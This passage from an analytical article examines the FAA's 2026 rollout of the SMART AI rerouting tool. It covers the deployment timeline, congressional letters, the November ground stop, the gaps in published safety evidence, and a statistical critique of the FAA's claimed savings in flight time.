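Four chances to stop a bad reroute give less protection if everyone relies on the same data. Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of unsafe proposals. If their mistakes are independent, 6.4% of unsafe proposals get past all three, but that rises to 40% if they all make the same mistakes because they see the same wrong forecast. The airline's dispatcher adds a different kind of check because she knows the aircraft's fuel and schedule, but she is not responsible for controllers' workload along the new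 route.

SMART does not separate aircraft or give instructions to pilots. Bedford said it runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, and that controllers keep their authority over separation. This rules out some serious failures, such as a software fault that removes aircraft from a controller's screen, but a controller with full authority could still receive too many aircraft, as in the West and East example.

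### From Washington to all 22 centres

As of June, the FAA planned to start with high-altitude traffic and expand as it validated the process, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. Days in the table run from the launch, so the planned 90-day validation period would end on 20 December.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---:|---|
| 21 September | 0 | Limited use begins around Washington |
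| 9 October | 18 | More than two dozen members of Congress ask the FAA to pause SMART |
| 13 October | 22 | 23 House Democrats request an audit |
| During October | – | Use expands to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions |
| 10 November | 50 | The FAA extends SMART to all 22 regional centres |
| 24 November | 64 | 24 House Democrats ask for evidence of validation |
| 1 December | 71 | Bedford tells a House subcommittee that validation with airlines continues |

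The 9 October letter asked for answers by 19 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). According to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), the 24 November letter set a deadline of 30 November and asked how air traffic control would keep operating if SMART failed.

A search up to early December found no published reply to either letter and no published safety assessment. The FAA did answer some concerns privately. Graham (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that Representative Don Beyer, who had been sceptical, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries.

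The lawmakers sent their audit request to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They set no deadline, and the search found no GAO report on SMART.

### The ground stop of 13 November

The nationwide ground stop came three days after the expansion, so some people suspected a connection. Ryan reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause and said the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

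The reported cause was a fault in the telecommunications network. A technician for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, after an earlier attempt had failed. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Bedford told the House subcommittee that the technician forced the installation through and set off a flood of messages that overloaded old copper lines.

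Three accounts of the underlying fault differ, but none involves SMART. Head Topics' *Duffy seeks stricter FAA contractor oversight* reports that Bedford blamed a flawed fibre-optic line, while Duffy told a Senate subcommittee the next day that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

The ground stop still complicates the evaluation because it fell within the 90 days. Delays on 13 November and during the recovery would make almost any comparison misleading. Analysts should exclude those days from the delay figures, using a rule that does not depend on how SMART performed. They should report separately how staff used SMART during the disruption.

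### The public evidence for each step

In the table below, *shown* means an outsider can cite a dated event or a specific figure from someone other than the FAA. *Asserted* means officials have made the claim without publishing evidence. *Not disclosed* means the search found no public information, which does not prove that the FAA skipped the step.

| Step | What the public record contains | Status |
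|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | A safety officer works within the project | Asserted |
| Safety criteria and signed risk assessment | Nothing found | Not disclosed |
| Automatic rule check or formal proof | Nothing found | Not disclosed |
| Simulation | An accuracy figure of "about 96%" and a statement that testing took place | Asserted |
| Simulation with controllers | Nothing found | Not disclosed |
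| Staff training | Officials say that employees received it; lawmakers say it was limited | Asserted and disputed |
| Staged introduction | Washington, then three more regions, then all 22 centres | Shown |
| Conditions for each expansion | Bedford named no benchmarks when asked | Not disclosed |
| Local power to refuse | Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, according to Delta | Shown |
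| Benefit | 180 flights saved an average of 10 minutes each | Asserted |

The 9 October letter asks whether the FAA completed and signed a safety risk management document, and requests a copy if it did. It also asks whether an official formally decided to begin operational use, and whether anyone waived or shortened a review to meet the launch date. The FAA's manual normally requires a safety panel for new functions in decision support tools, so the document may well exist. Even a short extract with the hazards, targets and monitoring plan would let outsiders judge whether the panel considered sectors that receive rerouted traffic.

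The lawmakers also ask whether the Department of Transportation considers SMART high-impact AI under White House memorandum M-25-21, quoting the memorandum's category of "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit". The FAA could argue that SMART falls outside this category because it is an advisory planning tool, but no determination is public.

**Simulation.** According to Davis, officials said SMART went through phased operational testing and assessments before it expanded beyond Washington. The 96% figure that CAPA reported in May is undefined and doesn't show how well SMART predicts the effects of a reroute. The results requested in the October letter, which would cover severe weather, degraded data and outages, would be much more informative.

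**Controller involvement.** The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, says it took no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART. Individual controllers might still have helped, but the union could have chosen representatives who were free to criticise the tool. According to the October letter, which cites several sources, frontline workers learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all.

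That account and the officials' statement about training could both be true. The FAA may have trained the specialists at the new operations centre thoroughly while telling staff at local facilities very little. But local managers are the ones who have to notice that a reroute would overload their sectors. The November letter also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. The reports are unproven, but any retaliation would weaken the safeguard, which depends on reviewers feeling free to refuse.

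The FAA introduced SMART in stages, and at the launch Duffy told FedScoop and other reporters that the agency would "slow roll" it. The public record does not show what result justified each expansion. Bedford said the FAA widened use because aviation stakeholders wanted to try SMART on routes outside the capital region. Their interest suggests the tool is useful to them, but it is not evidence about controllers' workload.

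The first 50 days of the deployment fell between late September and early November, so they included neither a winter nor a summer thunderstorm season. Expanding to all 22 centres on day 50 also left no region without SMART to serve as a comparison for the remaining 40 days. The expansion was not necessarily a mistake, because the FAA may have based it on the number of reroutes tested, which might be a better criterion than the number of days.

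### What the 180 flights show

The FAA said on 10 November that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. The savings total 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons in 50 days. Reports differ on whether all the flights were in the Washington area. Later in November, the agency's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, gave a national total of more than 200 flights, with the same average savings.

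These savings are plausible. Some flights saved much more than 10 minutes, including 42 minutes on one from Tampa to Dallas, according to Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*. To judge whether SMART caused the savings, an outsider would need to know what the FAA compared the flights with, how it selected them and what happened to other traffic.

**The baseline.** The FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what period it used for comparison, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026). The choice could change the result completely. Suppose SMART gives a flight a route that takes 160 minutes on a stormy day:

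| Compared with | Flying time (minutes) | Apparent saving (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The first plan, with a long detour around the storm | 185 | 25 |
| The shorter detour that the dispatcher would have found later without SMART | 168 | 8 |
| The usual route in good weather | 150 | −10 |

SMART's true benefit is the 8 minutes. Comparing with the first plan would credit SMART with savings that existing methods already achieve. Airlines have used software to find shortcuts around storms since at least 2012, when NASA ran a trial with American Airlines.

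If the 10 minutes come from flying times that SMART predicted, rather than times the FAA measured, they probably overstate the saving, because a search tends to pick routes whose benefits it has overestimated.

The 180 flights include only those for which the specialists, the facility and the airline all accepted a reroute. A fair assessment would also count recommendations that somebody refused and those that a crew could not fly as planned. Some of the 180 flights may also have lost time. If 140 flights saved 15 minutes each and 40 lost 7.5 minutes each, the average saving would still be 10 minutes.

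The flights appear to cluster on a few days. Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights in Atlanta accepted SMART reroutes around weather on 4 November. If all 29 count towards the national total of just over 200, one airline in one region accounted for about one seventh of that total in a single day. The average could therefore depend heavily on a few storms.

Each rerouted flight leaves some sectors and enters others. The published figures cover only the rerouted flights, so they would not show an overload elsewhere or a delay to traffic already there. They could also understate the benefit, since flights that stay on the original route may have less congestion. SMART's weather advice to the command centre may also help many more flights without rerouting any of them. Counts of overloaded sectors with and without the reroutes would help show which effect is larger.

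The 180 reroutes are unlikely to have a visible effect on total delay figures. They average 3.6 a day and save a combined 36 minutes daily, which is about half a second per flight in a region with 4,000 daily flights.

The FAA could measure the saving on individual flights much more easily. After its specialists approve a reroute, a computer could randomly either send it on or leave the flight's existing plan in place. If differences between actual and originally planned flying times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the formula used earlier for trial days shows that 36 flights in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 10 minutes. The FAA had more than twice the 72 flights required. Withholding 36 good reroutes would add six hours of flying time, at 10 minutes each, and the estimate would account for any time dispatchers saved without SMART.

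This design works for measuring the saving on each flight while reroutes are rare. If SMART rerouted many flights through the same sectors, the two groups would affect each other, and the FAA would have to assign whole days or regions to the groups instead of individual flights.

**Safety.** Public reports mention no safety events among the 180 flights, but the FAA has not published a count. Even if there were none, the 95% upper bound on the event rate would be about 1.7% per flight, by the 3/*n* rule. If SMART later rerouted 200 flights a day, a rate just below that bound would mean about three events a day.

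The FAA would need 30,000 reroutes without an event to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. That would take about 23 years at 3.6 reroutes a day, or 150 days at 200 a day. The calculation treats the flights as independent, so a cluster like the one in Atlanta provides less evidence than its size suggests. An early record of this length can reveal a very dangerous system, but it is no substitute for the safety analysis.

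### Where the parties disagree

The FAA's main argument is that SMART is a planning tool whose recommendations people can refuse at several points. On that view, it needs less evidence than software that separates aircraft, and starting with a few reroutes a day limits the harm from any mistake. Dave Riley, a retired controller with more than 20 years at the FAA, told WWNO that he was not worried about the tool going out of control, because people still keep aircraft apart. But he doubted it would do much about the controller shortage.

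Airlines strongly support the project. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said SMART "has the potential to significantly reduce delays and cancellations during weather ...", according to ExecutiveGov. Delta says it has already seen benefits. Airlines are well placed to judge time and fuel on their own flights, but they know less about the sectors those flights cross. Before the launch, some airline officials also told Politico that the tool was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations", according to the October letter.

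The controllers' union has not opposed SMART. It says it cannot comment on the effect on controllers because it was not involved, and that new technology should complement controllers' professional judgment. The Professional Airline Flight Control Association, a dispatchers' union, takes a similar position, and its director of government affairs, Jim Starnes, said the tool's impact "remains to be seen".

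Lawmakers who criticise the deployment accept that air traffic control needs modernising but object to the lack of evidence. They point out that controllers are overworked and cite research on automation bias, including Parasuraman and Manzey's review. They also question why the FAA started in congested airspace near Washington, where a mid-air collision had killed 67 people the year before. Starting there can reveal problems that would not appear in quiet airspace, but a mistake could also do more harm.

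At the December hearing, Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, challenged the FAA's central claim that SMART left controllers' procedures unchanged. If that were true, he said, aviation labour groups should be saying the same, but "we are hearing the opposite". The committee's *Examining the Delivery of the Brand-New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS)* lists Bedford as the only witness, so the subcommittee did not hear testimony from controllers.

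The FAA is right that a planning tool does not need the same proof as a collision avoidance system. But the argument that humans remain in control is incomplete, because a reroute can add work for a controller who had no part in approving it. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told NewsChannel 5 that no other country operates a comparable AI tool, so the agency cannot rely on an operating record from elsewhere.

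The requested GAO audit could resolve more of the dispute than further public statements would. According to MeriTalk, the lawmakers want the GAO to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments, its plans for testing and certification, and whether it has set measurable standards for safety and reliability. Auditors with access to internal documents could determine which checks the FAA completed before 21 September and what evidence it had when it expanded SMART on 10 November.
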